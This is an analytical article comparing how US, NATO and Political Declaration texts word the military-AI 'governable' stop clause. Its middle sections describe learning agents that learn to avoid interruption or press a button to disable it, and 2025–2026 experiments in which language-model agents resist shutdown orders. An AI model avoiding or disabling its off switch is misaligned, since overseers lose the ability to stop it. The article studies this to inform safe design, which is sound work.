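# The "governable" principle in military AI: from the US Defense Innovation Board to NATO and the Political Declaration

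## The five texts and the parts of the clause

Governability is the principle that a military artificial intelligence (AI) system must stay controllable after it is fielded, and in particular that there must be a way to stop it when it misbehaves. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board ("the Board"), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Pentagon's AI be "governable". The US Department of Defense ("the Department", which now also uses the name Department of War) adopted a reworded version in February 2020. NATO wrote its own version in 2021. In 2023 the US State Department put the idea into a declaration that other governments could join, then reworded the clause about nine months later.

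Each version is one to three sentences long and has the same two parts. The detection clause covers the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or consequences. The stopping clause covers disengaging or deactivating a system that has begun to do something its designers or users did not intend. The five versions share much of their vocabulary. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, calls NATO's principles "substantially similar" to the Department's. That is fair for the two lists as wholes, but the entries on governability differ in several places.

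### Who issued each text, and what force it has

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* came from a study that the U.S. Department of Defense requested in July 2018. Over 15 months the Board consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments, and tested its draft in a classified "red team" session and a table-top exercise. It approved the result by a vote at a public meeting, as Inside Defense reported the same day. The Department's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* says the meeting took place at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. "Governable" is the last of the five principles, after responsible, equitable, traceable and reliable.

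The Defense Innovation Board could only advise the Department of Defense. It wrote that it "does not speak for DoD" and left the decision on what to do with the principles solely to the Department. It introduced the principles by recommending that the Department "should set the goal that its use of AI systems is" governable, among other qualities. The principles cover both combat and non-combat systems.

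Four months later, the U.S. Department of Defense adopted the Board's advice as policy under Secretary of Defense Mark Esper. Its press release of 24 February 2020, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, kept the Board's five headings and its combat and non-combat scope but rewrote the sentences under them, replacing "should" with "will". The Department made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon office, the focal point for putting the principles into practice. The principles are the Department's commitments about its own conduct, not a statute, and the release contains no penalty for a programme that ignores them. The Department said they built on duties it already had under the US Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the body of federal law on the armed forces), the law of war and existing treaties.

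NATO included six Principles of Responsible Use in the summary of its AI strategy, dated 22 October 2021. Lawfulness has its own entry, which it lacks in the American lists, and governability is the fifth entry. Both NATO as an organisation and its member states "commit" to following the principles in any AI application that they build or may field. That verb is firm, but the language around it is softer. The principles do not change existing national and international obligations, and Allies should treat them as a "baseline", since the summary acknowledges that some Allies already had national principles. The summary contains no procedure for dealing with an Ally that falls short, so the commitment is best understood as political.

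The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy ("the Declaration") exists in two versions. The arms control bureau of the U.S. Department of State issued the earlier one on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. Representatives of 57 governments agreed on a separate "call to action" at the same summit. The United States was seeking support for the February Declaration, but when *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* appeared on 30 October 2023, the State Department had not announced any supporters.

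The revised Declaration had 32 endorsing States when Vice President Kamala Harris announced their support on 1 November 2023, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by two US defence officials, one of whom helped to develop the text. However, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (AGORA, 2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, dates the revised version to 9 November. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number of endorsing States at 47 later that month. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) put it at 54 at the States' first plenary meeting in March 2024.

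Neither version of the Declaration is legally binding. The Washington Times (2023) introduced the February text as a "proposed arms control agreement", but quoted a State Department statement that referred to "non-legally binding guidelines". Steene and Jenks write that the November text neither changes the legal obligations of endorsing States nor adds to them. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons objected to the lack of binding force. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the February Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

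The November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* does commit endorsing States to something. Its ten measures, lettered A to J, all use the verb "should", but a list after them sets out what endorsing States "will" do. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public, and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. The promise to implement therefore covers governability, which is measure J, though the word itself no longer appears.

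All five texts cover more than weapons. NATO's principles cover all types of AI applications. Steene and Jenks explain that the Declaration's "military AI capabilities" include decision aids for commanders, intelligence software, and systems for payroll, recruitment and promotion. The stopping clause therefore has to make sense for both a missile and an accounting program.

The texts do not share a definition of AI either. The Board defined AI as a wide range of information-processing techniques for goal-oriented tasks, partly because this definition includes the older rule-based software that the Department has used for some 40 years. It counted any system with an AI component as an "AI system". The Declaration defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. This is very close to the definition in the Department's 2018 AI strategy, which the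 Board had criticised for using human intelligence as its benchmark. The Department's release and NATO's summary do not define AI.

### "Disengage" and "deactivate"

None of the five texts defines "disengage" or "deactivate", the two central verbs of the stopping clause. The long supporting document that accompanied the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* has an appendix of 17 definitions, including "algorithm", "transfer learning" and "verification", but neither verb is among them. The November Declaration ends with working definitions of only AI and autonomy.

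In ordinary usage, to disengage a system is to make it break off what it is doing, though it may stay switched on. To deactivate it is to switch off the system or one of its functions. If a surveillance drone starts to follow the wrong vehicle, an operator who orders it to break away and circle has disengaged it. An operator who turns off its tracking software has deactivated that function, and one who lands the drone and cuts the power has deactivated the whole system. With a payroll program, holding back a batch of payments would be disengaging it, and shutting the program down would be deactivating it.

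The meanings of "disengage" and "deactivate" overlap. Pilots "disengage" an autopilot by switching it off and taking the controls, which deactivates a function under the definitions above. "Disengage" is also ambiguous for weapons, because in military language to engage a target is to attack it. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Board cited, concerns weapons that can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Disengaging such a weapon could mean only stopping its attack while it continues to search for targets.

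The Defense Innovation Board's own usage does not settle the matter. Its supporting document also discusses interrupting systems safely, isolating them, and cases where a system should "halt its actions", but does not classify any of these as disengagement or deactivation. "Deactivate" appears in a passage borrowed from the Department's law of war manual, on weapons built to "deactivate automatically after a certain period of time". Those weapons deactivate on a timer, so the word alone does not imply that a person deactivates the system.

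### Six parts, side by side

The Department's 2020 sentence is the plainest of the five and the easiest to divide into parts. The first part gives the party that has to act and the verb that binds it: "The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities". The second is what those capabilities must be able to detect and avoid, "unintended consequences". The other three make up the stopping clause: a response ("disengage or deactivate"), the systems it applies to ("deployed systems", those already in service), and a trigger ("unintended behavior"). The sentence doesn't specify who may do the stopping, but the Board's did, so any comparison needs a separate row for it.

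The table's quotations for the Board, the Department and NATO come from the official texts. Those for the February 2023 Declaration come from Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, a trade-press article that reprinted all twelve measures of that version, including the clause as the eleventh. Those for the November 2023 version come from the copy on the website of Japan's foreign ministry. Its measure J is identical to the one in the copies in AGORA and in Steene and Jenks.

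| Part of the clause | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | U.S. Department of Defense, February 2020 | NATO, October 2021 | Declaration, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act, and the verb | "DoD AI systems should be designed and engineered" | "The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities" | "Allies and NATO commit"; applications "will be developed and used" | "States should design and engineer military AI capabilities" | "States should implement appropriate safeguards" |
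| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who may stop the system | "human or automated" | No wording | No wording; "appropriate human-machine interaction" is a separate item | No wording | No wording |
| What the stop consists of | "disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" | "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" | "respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" |
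| Which systems | "deployed systems" | "deployed systems" | "systems" | "deployed systems" | "deployed systems" |
| What triggers the stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | "unintended behaviour" | "unintended behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Some wording falls outside these rows. The Board, the Department and NATO all began the clause by requiring that a system fulfil its intended function or functions, or be used for them. Both versions of the Declaration put that idea in a separate measure. After the stopping clause, the February Declaration also calls on States to adopt "other appropriate safeguards" against "serious failures", and suggests drawing these from the safeguards for military systems in general and from those for civilian AI.

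The changes, redraft by redraft, are these:

- In February 2020 the Department changed "should" to "will" and "harm or disruption" to "consequences", and took out "human or automated" and "escalatory or other".
- In October 2021 NATO added human-machine interaction, put "take steps, such as" in front of the two kinds of stop, and left out "deployed".
- In February 2023 the State Department addressed the clause to States, went back to "should", kept the Department's wording on detecting and stopping, and added the sentences on other safeguards.
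- In November 2023 the revised Declaration put "appropriate safeguards" first, turned detecting and responding into examples of them and disengaging or deactivating into examples of responding, and dropped both the word "serious" and the sentence on where to find safeguards.

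## What the Board meant by "governable"

The Board explained its clause on pages 38 to 41 of its supporting document. It set out why AI systems need a way to be stopped and what designers should do about it. A footnote describes a stricter requirement that the Board considered and rejected.

### Why a tested system still needs a stop

The Defense Innovation Board began its argument with the premise that AI systems "will fail to achieve their stated function" and that some of the failures may be surprising. Earlier in the document, it gave the examples of image-recognition software that confuses a turtle with a rifle, which no small child would do, and a self-driving car that takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The Board expected many such failures in the "open world", where conditions are complex and keep changing.

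Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Under "reliable", the principle just before "governable", the Board asked that every system have an explicit domain of use and be tested within it. But it conceded that adequate testing of several AI systems working together "may in fact be impossible", because there are too many situations to try or simulate. For systems that keep learning after they enter service, even defining the domain is very hard.

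Governability covers what happens when a system moves outside its domain. Suppose engineers train a vehicle detector on desert images and test it in the desert, and a unit then takes it to a snow-covered city. The reliability principle covers how the detector performs in the desert, but in the city the unit depends on someone or something noticing that the detector has gone wrong, and on having a way to stop it.

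The Board's other premise was that humans "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time", given the scale of interactions, the time and the cost. Being in the loop means taking part in each decision as the system makes it. The Board's chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sounded stricter in Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, where he said that giving up "human control, human responsibility" would cross a line. The two positions are consistent only if control means the power to step in. The supporting document suggests this meaning, since it describes people as keeping a supervisory capacity and remaining "the responsible agents".

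If systems will sometimes fail and nobody will be watching every action, engineers have to build in ways to limit the damage beforehand. This is why the words "designed and engineered" appear at the start of the clause.

Footnote 84 gives "harm" a wider meaning than it has in the principle on equitable AI, where it refers to harm to persons. Here, the Defense Innovation Board wrote, it may also mean harm to the Department's technical infrastructure, its communications, or its ability to conduct operations or make decisions. A logistics program that jammed the military's own network would therefore count as causing harm, even if nobody got hurt.

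The Board ends its account by saying that operators should understand what could follow from deploying a system to its full extent, and that the Department "should not use that system" if such deployment may lead to unintended harmful outcomes. Governability in this sense includes deciding not to field a system at all, a consequence that appears in none of the five versions of the clause.

### What designers should do

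The Defense Innovation Board named three areas for attention. One is a catalogue of possible failures, which it called an "ontology", covering their type, number and scope and the scale of harm from each. Its examples of causes were enemy attack or manipulation, influences the designers left out of their model, a system's ability to modify itself, and faults in how people and machines work together. The Board wanted users as well as designers to have this catalogue. That makes sense for the stopping clause, since an operator has to recognise unintended behaviour before responding to it.

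Designers also need to know which features of a system matter for its safety. The Board relied on a list by scholars at Cambridge University, which includes how the system and its environment affect each other, how the system is distributed, how it interacts with other systems, and how it can be supervised. These features affect how hard the system is to stop. For example, an operator can shut down a program on one computer by cutting its power, but a program running across forty drones has no single power supply to cut.

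The remaining area is architecture. For complex systems, the Board recommended isolation, so that a fault in one part does not spread, and "graceful failure", in which a system loses functions gradually instead of collapsing. It also wanted AI systems to monitor themselves. It wrote that they need to "know when they do not know something" and to detect when they have left their intended domain, so that they can refer the matter to a human operator or halt. The Board considered this less important for mature, low-risk applications and acknowledged that more research was needed.

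Self-monitoring connects the two parts of the clause, because the mechanism that detects a problem can also trigger the stop. The Board was less consistent about interruption. It called an architecture for safe interruptibility "vital" in one place but asked for one only "where appropriate" in two others. The clause itself does not include that qualification.

### How a learning system comes to avoid its off switch

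Interrupting a machine is usually easy, but it is harder when the machine learns from being interrupted. The Board cited two technical papers on this problem, both about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying a box in, because carrying matters more to the owner. But half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns became part of what the robot learned about its task.

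An agent can also learn to tamper with the switch. In a small simulated world in *Parenting* (2019), an agent heads for a goal past a pink cell, where an interruption has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the run. A purple button elsewhere removes the pink cell. An agent rewarded only for speed learns to press the button first. Nobody has to program in a fear of shutdown or a drive to survive, because a frozen agent scores less. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the general point that if shutdown is worth 0, an agent that expects any future reward other than 0 has a reason either to prevent its own shutdown or to bring it about.

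"Safe interruptibility" aims for the agent to do neither. Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an agent should act as if no one will ever interrupt it again, even after operators have interrupted it several times. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour rather than as part of its environment. When the signal comes, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as stopping or backing away. The signal may come from a person with a remote control or from a system that automatically detects that the robot is at the edge of a cliff.

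Whether this works depends on the learning rule. The paper compares two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Each keeps a table that estimates how much reward every action will eventually bring in every situation, and corrects the table after each step. The correction in Q-learning is based on

reward received + γ × (value of the best action available next),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next. To see the difference, treat the shutdown in the rain as a forced action and ignore γ. Q-learning still values a step outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best thing the robot could do from there. Sarsa averages in the shutdowns, arrives at about 0.5, and keeps the robot indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is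 not, though a small change to Sarsa's rule repairs it.

A simpler remedy would be to switch off learning whenever someone presses the button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that this can fall short because, if the press in effect ends the learning trial, the agent still collects less reward in that trial than it otherwise would have. Orseau and Armstrong point out that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data can itself introduce a bias.

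Their proof has a limitation that the Board did not mention. An agent that operators interrupt too often can't explore enough to learn its task, so it must sometimes ignore the button while it is learning. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong use, the probability that a press takes effect is 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, about one press in seven fails after a thousand steps, and about one in fourteen after a million. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but this is still an undesirable property in a military stop button. The paper also allows the interruption mechanism to be added after training, which avoids the problem. That works for a system that no longer learns in service, but the Board was worried about systems that keep learning.

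### Several agents at once

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that the difficulty grows when several agents learn together. In its example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's brake still works, but he can no longer use it safely, even when there is snow on the road.

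The paper finds that agents that observe one another's actions can meet its definition of safe interruptibility if they use a suitable learning rule and explore enough. Agents that see only their own actions can't, unless each receives a signal after every step showing whether any agent was interrupted, which lets it discard the affected experience.

The Defense Innovation Board overstated the reach of this work when it cited it as extending safe interruptibility to "multi-agent and dynamic environments" and called it of particular interest for the Department's open, real-world deployments. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume a finite number of situations, which the agents observe completely, and they leave neural networks to future work. Agents on a battlefield would not have such a complete view, and an enemy's machines will not send a signal when their operators interrupt them. The Board could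 fairly take from the paper its warning that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", but training an agent not to avoid the switch is.

### Research on shutdown in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have moved from small simulated worlds to agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by writing text and running commands. These agents raise a different problem because a language model often receives its order to stop as an instruction, in the same form as its task, and has to give one priority over the other. The proofs about Q-learning do not cover this case, because they concern an agent that updates a table of values and a mechanism that overrides its actions.

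Researchers disagree about what the experiments show. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cites *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a September 2025 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. It also cites a July 2025 post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who ask in its title whether the cause is self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. If the model misunderstood its instructions, engineers might fix the problem by making them clearer, whereas a learned tendency to avoid shutdown would call for changes in training or a stop mechanism that the model cannot reach.

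*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests whether agents stop when an authorised operator tells them to. It covers seven current models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on two sets of software tasks and on logs from real developers. One reason the agents gave for not complying was task prioritisation. This resembles the warehouse robot in that the unfinished job competes with the command to stop, though an agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour. The paper also examines how easily the models could tell that they were being tested, which affects how far the results apply to ordinary use.

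This evidence shows that the problem the Board cited in 2019 remains open for the kind of AI that has since become dominant, though none of it comes from testing a military system. It also shows that the Board's two verbs differ in practice. Telling a language-model agent to break off its task works only if the agent complies, while shutting off its computer doesn't depend on compliance, as long as the agent can't interfere with the shutdown.

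### The stricter rule in footnote 85

In footnote 85, the Defense Innovation Board considered a stricter requirement, writing that it was "worth discussing" whether the Department should design AI systems that "can be disabled completely". Its one reason against the idea was that the Department might already use non-AI systems that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", so a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". The Board also conceded that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and it gave these considerations together as its reason for the wording it chose.

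The result is a compromise. "Disengagement or deactivation" gives designers a choice, and the clause does not require the stop to be complete or always available. Read literally, though, it calls for some way to stop any deployed system that misbehaves, even a weapon past the point of recall. An AI-guided missile with no means of aborting its attack would not meet this requirement. The footnote suggests that the Board did not want that outcome, so the clause is stricter than the explanation beneath it.

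The argument's factual premise is sound. The Department has long accepted weapons that act without further human input. The Board gave no examples in the footnote, but an artillery shell is an obvious one. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons excludes unguided munitions and mines, and the Board itself listed the Army's Claymore mine and several Navy mines among the excluded weapons.

There is also a reasonable case for applying the same rule to similar weapons. Suppose two missiles each have a flight time of 20 seconds, but one uses a conventional seeker and the other a neural network that no longer learns. If tests show that the second hits the wrong object less often, requiring an abort link only for the second could lead commanders to choose the missile that does more harm. An enemy may also jam an abort link or imitate its signal. Orseau and Armstrong address imitation by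 having the agent respond only to designated signals, such as a digitally signed message, but this does not prevent jamming.

This case concerns only munitions after launch, but the Board's principles apply equally to maintenance software and personnel systems, which can be shut down at any time. The Board could have required a way to shut down every AI system completely, with an exception for munitions in flight. Instead, it used a feature of some weapons to justify looser wording for all AI systems.

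The comparison also leaves out why people tolerate weapons that they can't recall. A gunner can judge roughly where a shell will land before firing it, because its path is set once it leaves the barrel. Much more is undecided at launch with a machine that searches an area for hours and chooses its own targets, and the ability to recall it makes up for some of what its user could not foresee. The Department's own law of war manual already said, in a passage that the Defense Innovation Board reprinted in an appendix, that the duty to take precautions "may be more significant" for weapons with "more sophisticated autonomous functions". Its examples of precautions are monitoring the weapon and building it to deactivate automatically.

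The objection that an obligation "could constrain the Department" is weak by itself, since a principle that constrains nothing has no use. The Board would have needed to show that the constraint would do more harm than the accidents it would prevent, and it did not try to. It did write in its conclusion that it had not designed the principles "to restrict the Department's capabilities".

The more fundamental objection is that a learning system, unlike a shell, may come to evade a working recall mechanism. Danny Hillis, a Board member and co-founder of Applied Invention, made this point when the Board presented its recommendations. He said that AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules", as Federal News Network reported, and that some of this behaviour is "kind of self-preserving". He considered it one of the most dangerous potential aspects of AI and called for a reliable "off switch".

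The Board's documents give different views of how far AI differs from other technologies. In the main document, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that uncertainty about unintended consequences "is not unique to AI". In the supporting document, it described AI as different "in degree, rather than kind", but only "in some respects", and listed problems that shells do not have, such as the need to certify repeatedly that a system has not learned behaviour outside its intended use. Footnote 85 contains both views, and the Board does not choose between them there.

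The objection applies to only some of what the Board called AI. The Board's definition includes rule-based software that never learns. A system that engineers freeze before fielding can't learn new ways around its switch in service, though it may have picked up a tendency to avoid the switch in training. A better rule would have tied the strength of the stop to how much a system learns and how long it acts alone, whatever it is called. Under that rule, the Board's reasoning would hold for little besides the 20-second missile.

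### How the Board reached its wording

Schmidt gave the work to the Board's Science and Technology Subcommittee. In August 2018 the Department set up its own informal working group to help, which included roughly 25 organisations and some foreign partners and met monthly. The Defense Innovation Board then held expert sessions at Harvard in January 2019, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. Public hearings were planned alongside all three, but the Harvard hearing did not take place because a federal government shutdown closed the office that had to publish the notice for it.

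The guests included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Board stated that taking part did not imply endorsement. In a separate session, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" the draft. They raised operational problems that the principles might make worse, and the Board revised the text to avoid "compromising mission effectiveness". The worry in footnote 85 about constraining the Department is similar, though the Board did not say whether it came from that session.

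Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the project, wrote the supporting document with members of the subcommittee. According to Federal News Network, the Board started with 25 draft principles and cut them to five.

The source of the wording on governability is less clear. Roff, Board members and staff surveyed the existing sets of AI principles, and an appendix names many of them, from the OECD's to Google's. The Board thought the closest match was the guiding principles that a United Nations group of government experts had affirmed in August 2019, but those cover only weapons. The Board found no other military that had published an approach to ethical AI. It explained that it chose the word "traceable" to align with the OECD's principles, but it gave no such explanation for "governable" or for the sentence under that heading.

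Some of the wording has precedents in material that the Board quoted. The Department's directive describes weapons that let human operators "override operation", the law of war manual refers to weapons that "deactivate automatically", and a Harvard survey of AI principles found "human control of technology" to be a common theme. A review by researchers at ETH Zurich, however, found broad agreement on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but did not list control or shutdown separately. On this evidence, the Board probably wrote the sentence itself, drawing on military policy and research on AI safety.

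The text of the "governable" principle was not quite final when the Board met on 31 October 2019. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) printed the clause without "human or automated", which the Board added at the last minute.

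## "Human or automated": added in 2019, removed in 2020

"Human or automated" is the only phrase in the five stopping clauses that specifies who or what may stop a misbehaving system. The Board inserted it on 31 October 2019, after one member asked for an explicit mention of humans. The Department left it out of the principles it adopted on 24 February 2020.

### How the Board came to add the phrase

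The draft that members took into the public meeting called for AI systems that could detect and avoid unintended harm and "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehaved, but it did not mention people.

The agenda allowed half an hour for the AI principles. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", mainly among seven of the 12 participating members. Danny Hillis, who had warned that AI systems find ways around their rules, joined by phone, and technical difficulties made the exchange harder.

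Hillis told the meeting that the draft lacked a principle that "needs to be very explicitly stated". Defense Daily (2019) reported that he wanted every AI system in the Department to have a reliable means of "deactivation by a human if it's required". (The article prints "reliable need", probably a mishearing of "means".) CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* quotes his reason: AI systems keep "evolving kinds of behavior" that their designers struggle to predict. This is a good reason to want a human to be able to deactivate them, because engineers cannot program an automated monitor to catch behaviour they have not thought of.

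Eric Schmidt, the chairman, proposed a compromise that would let either a human or an automatic system stop the AI. Members accepted it and approved the report by voice vote. According to the minutes, the principles passed "with all in favor".

The compromise included the word Hillis wanted but not the rule he had asked for. His rule would have ensured that a person always had a reliable way to stop the system. The amended clause allowed an automatic stop instead of a human one and did not mention reliability.

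### Automatic cut-outs

Milo Medin, a Board member and Google vice president, explained the "automated" half of the phrase to reporters after the meeting. In Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019), he said that the Department should be able to detect problems and turn systems off "through an automated system". That system need not be AI, and he suggested conventional software with IF-THEN rules, which would be less intelligent than the AI it monitored but more predictable. A hardware cut-out could make some actions physically impossible.

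Medin gave Federal News Network a similar description, in which engineers decide what the software is "never supposed to do" and separate hardware or a dedicated processor enforces the limit. This separation can keep a fault in the main program from spreading to the device monitoring it, and makes the device harder for a learning system to tamper with. But such a system could still learn to avoid whatever triggers the cut-out, as the warehouse robot learned to avoid going outdoors.

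Breaking Defense compared the hardware version to the interrupter gear on old fighter planes, which stopped the machine gun from firing whenever a propeller blade was in front of it. The comparison is useful, but it blurs the two parts of the clause. Interrupter gear repeatedly blocks one harmful action while the gun works normally. This is a way of avoiding harm, so it belongs with the detection clause, whereas a monitor that detects a fault and cuts the power belongs with the stopping clause.

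Michael McQuade, who led the Board's work on the principles, told the same reporters that the language was neutral about whether a human, an automated system without AI, or an AI controls the switch. He said the Board's main concern was being able to detect when a system does something unintended. He also told Defense Daily that whether a machine or a person does the stopping is "probably not as relevant" as the general principle that the stop happens.

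McQuade's neutrality went further than Medin's argument. Medin defended automatic stops because simple rules are predictable, but "automated" in the final text also covers an AI that supervises another AI. Such a supervisor might recognise more kinds of trouble than a list of rules could, but it might also fail in the surprising ways that led the Board to ask for a stop. The clause does not require the supervisor to be simpler than the system it supervises, or separate from it.

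McQuade also described a firmer duty than the Board had written, telling Defense Daily that when a system shows unintended behaviour, "you have to deactivate it". The clause requires only the ability to stop a system and does not say whether anyone must use it. This is sensible, because some unintended behaviour is harmless and a shutdown in the middle of an operation may do more damage than the fault.

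### Why the Board made the change

Accounts differ on whether the amendment changed the clause's meaning. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2019) wrote that some members thought the draft "left too much to chance". On that account, the amendment closed a gap in the draft.

Breaking Defense reported the addition as a clarification. Medin told the publication that the original wording already allowed a human to stop an errant system, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Breaking Defense had interpreted the draft as a call for AI that diagnoses its own faults and deactivates whatever is causing them, which it considered beyond the AI of the time. It interpreted the amended text as letting either a person or a machine decide to deactivate the system. Asymmetric Dialogue's *Will the Pentagon adopt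 these five AI principles?* (2019), a blog's copy of a press report, describes the change as meant to stress that humans need a way to deactivate a system.

Breaking Defense is the better source on what members said because it quotes a named participant, while Klare does not identify the members he means. The accounts are partly compatible, since Hillis could have believed that leaving the role of humans implicit left too much to chance. But Medin and Hillis seem to have disagreed about what the draft already covered. If Medin was right, later deleting the phrase only made the principle somewhat less clear, but if the draft did have a gap, the deletion reopened it.

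The Arms Control Association had asked the Board in a statement for human control over all weapons, and also for autonomous systems to deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators. These requests are compatible, because an operator who has lost the radio link to a drone cannot stop it, and only a mechanism on board can. The debate was therefore not between arms-control campaigners who wanted human stops and a military that wanted automatic ones.

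### The Department's version

Dana Deasy, the Department's chief information officer, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, presented the adopted principles at a Pentagon briefing. The Department of Defense's video of the briefing, *DOD Officials Discuss Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), dates it to 21 February, but Navy Times places it on 24 February, the day of the official release.

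The new sentence was firmer in one respect. The Board, as an adviser, had written only that AI systems "should be designed and engineered" in a certain way. The Department wrote that it "will design and engineer" AI capabilities, which turned the recommendation into a promise by the Department. If the Department then fielded a system with no means of stopping it, a critic could say it had broken that promise, but could not sue on the basis of the principle alone.

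The Department changed "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" to "the ability to disengage or deactivate", so the text no longer specified who or what could stop a system. The Board's draft had used the same verbs before Hillis spoke. The Department's lawyers may have gone back to that draft, or they may have arrived at the same words by shortening a clumsy sentence. They also removed "escalatory or other", which shortened the description of what triggers a stop without changing who carries it out.

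Shanahan attributed most of the differences between the two lists to lawyers who wanted language suited to the Department. As Navy Times reported, he said the final version kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's recommendations. He also pointed out that the Department went further than the Board under "traceable", extending the requirement to understand AI systems from "technical experts" to all "relevant personnel".

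The example is fair, but it concerns a different principle. A broader duty to understand AI systems does not make up for a vaguer duty to be able to stop them. Shanahan's general explanation also does not explain the removal of this particular phrase. "Human or automated" contains no technical or legal term that would obviously trouble a lawyer, and McQuade read it as not committing the Department to either kind of stop.

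The phrase may have been deleted because the lawyers considered it redundant, since every stop is either human or automatic, or because they worried that someone would read it as a promise to provide both. Shanahan's remarks on the principles as a whole suggest a wish for flexibility. According to a report that PBS published, he told reporters that the Department had kept them broad to avoid tying soldiers to restrictions that could go out of date. In August 2019, he had said that there might be only "seconds and microseconds" for some decisions involving AI, a remark that the Defense Innovation Board quoted in its main document. Expecting that pace would be a reason to avoid promising a human stop for everything, but Shanahan did not give this as the reason for the deletion.

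Navy Times said at the time that dropping the phrase could be contentious among people worried about military AI. Schmidt, who had proposed the compromise, praised Secretary Esper's leadership in a statement that does not mention the wording. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told reporters that the principles might be "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She objected that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The word appears in the "responsible" principle, where the Department promises that its personnel will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

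Her objection matters more for governability than it first appears to, because anyone arguing that the principles require a human stop now has to rely mainly on the sentence about appropriate judgment, whose key word Suchman considered too loose. The Board's list used the word "human" twice, in the stopping clause and in a sentence about "human beings" exercising judgment. The Department removed it from the stopping clause and changed "human beings" to "DoD personnel". Personnel are human, but the word itself appears nowhere in the five adopted principles.

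### Who holds the ability to stop

The rewording also changed the grammar of the clause, and therefore who or what, under the principle, has the ability to stop a system.

The grammatical subject of the Board's draft was "DoD AI systems", so, read literally, the draft required the AI systems themselves to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems. A surveillance drone, for example, would need to notice that it was following the wrong vehicle and break off. The draft would also cover one AI that shuts down another. An ordinary off switch is hard to fit into this wording, because the ability to stop the drone is the operator's, and the drone only has to respond. Medin's view that the draft already allowed for human stops depends on a less literal reading.

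The amendment fixed this by asking for systems with the ability "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation", which means that someone or something else can stop the system. CNAS (2019), a summary of the principles from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the clause the same way. The AI system detects harm, while mechanisms must exist that allow a human or automated stop. Those mechanisms could be inside the drone, on a separate processor, or in the operator's control station.

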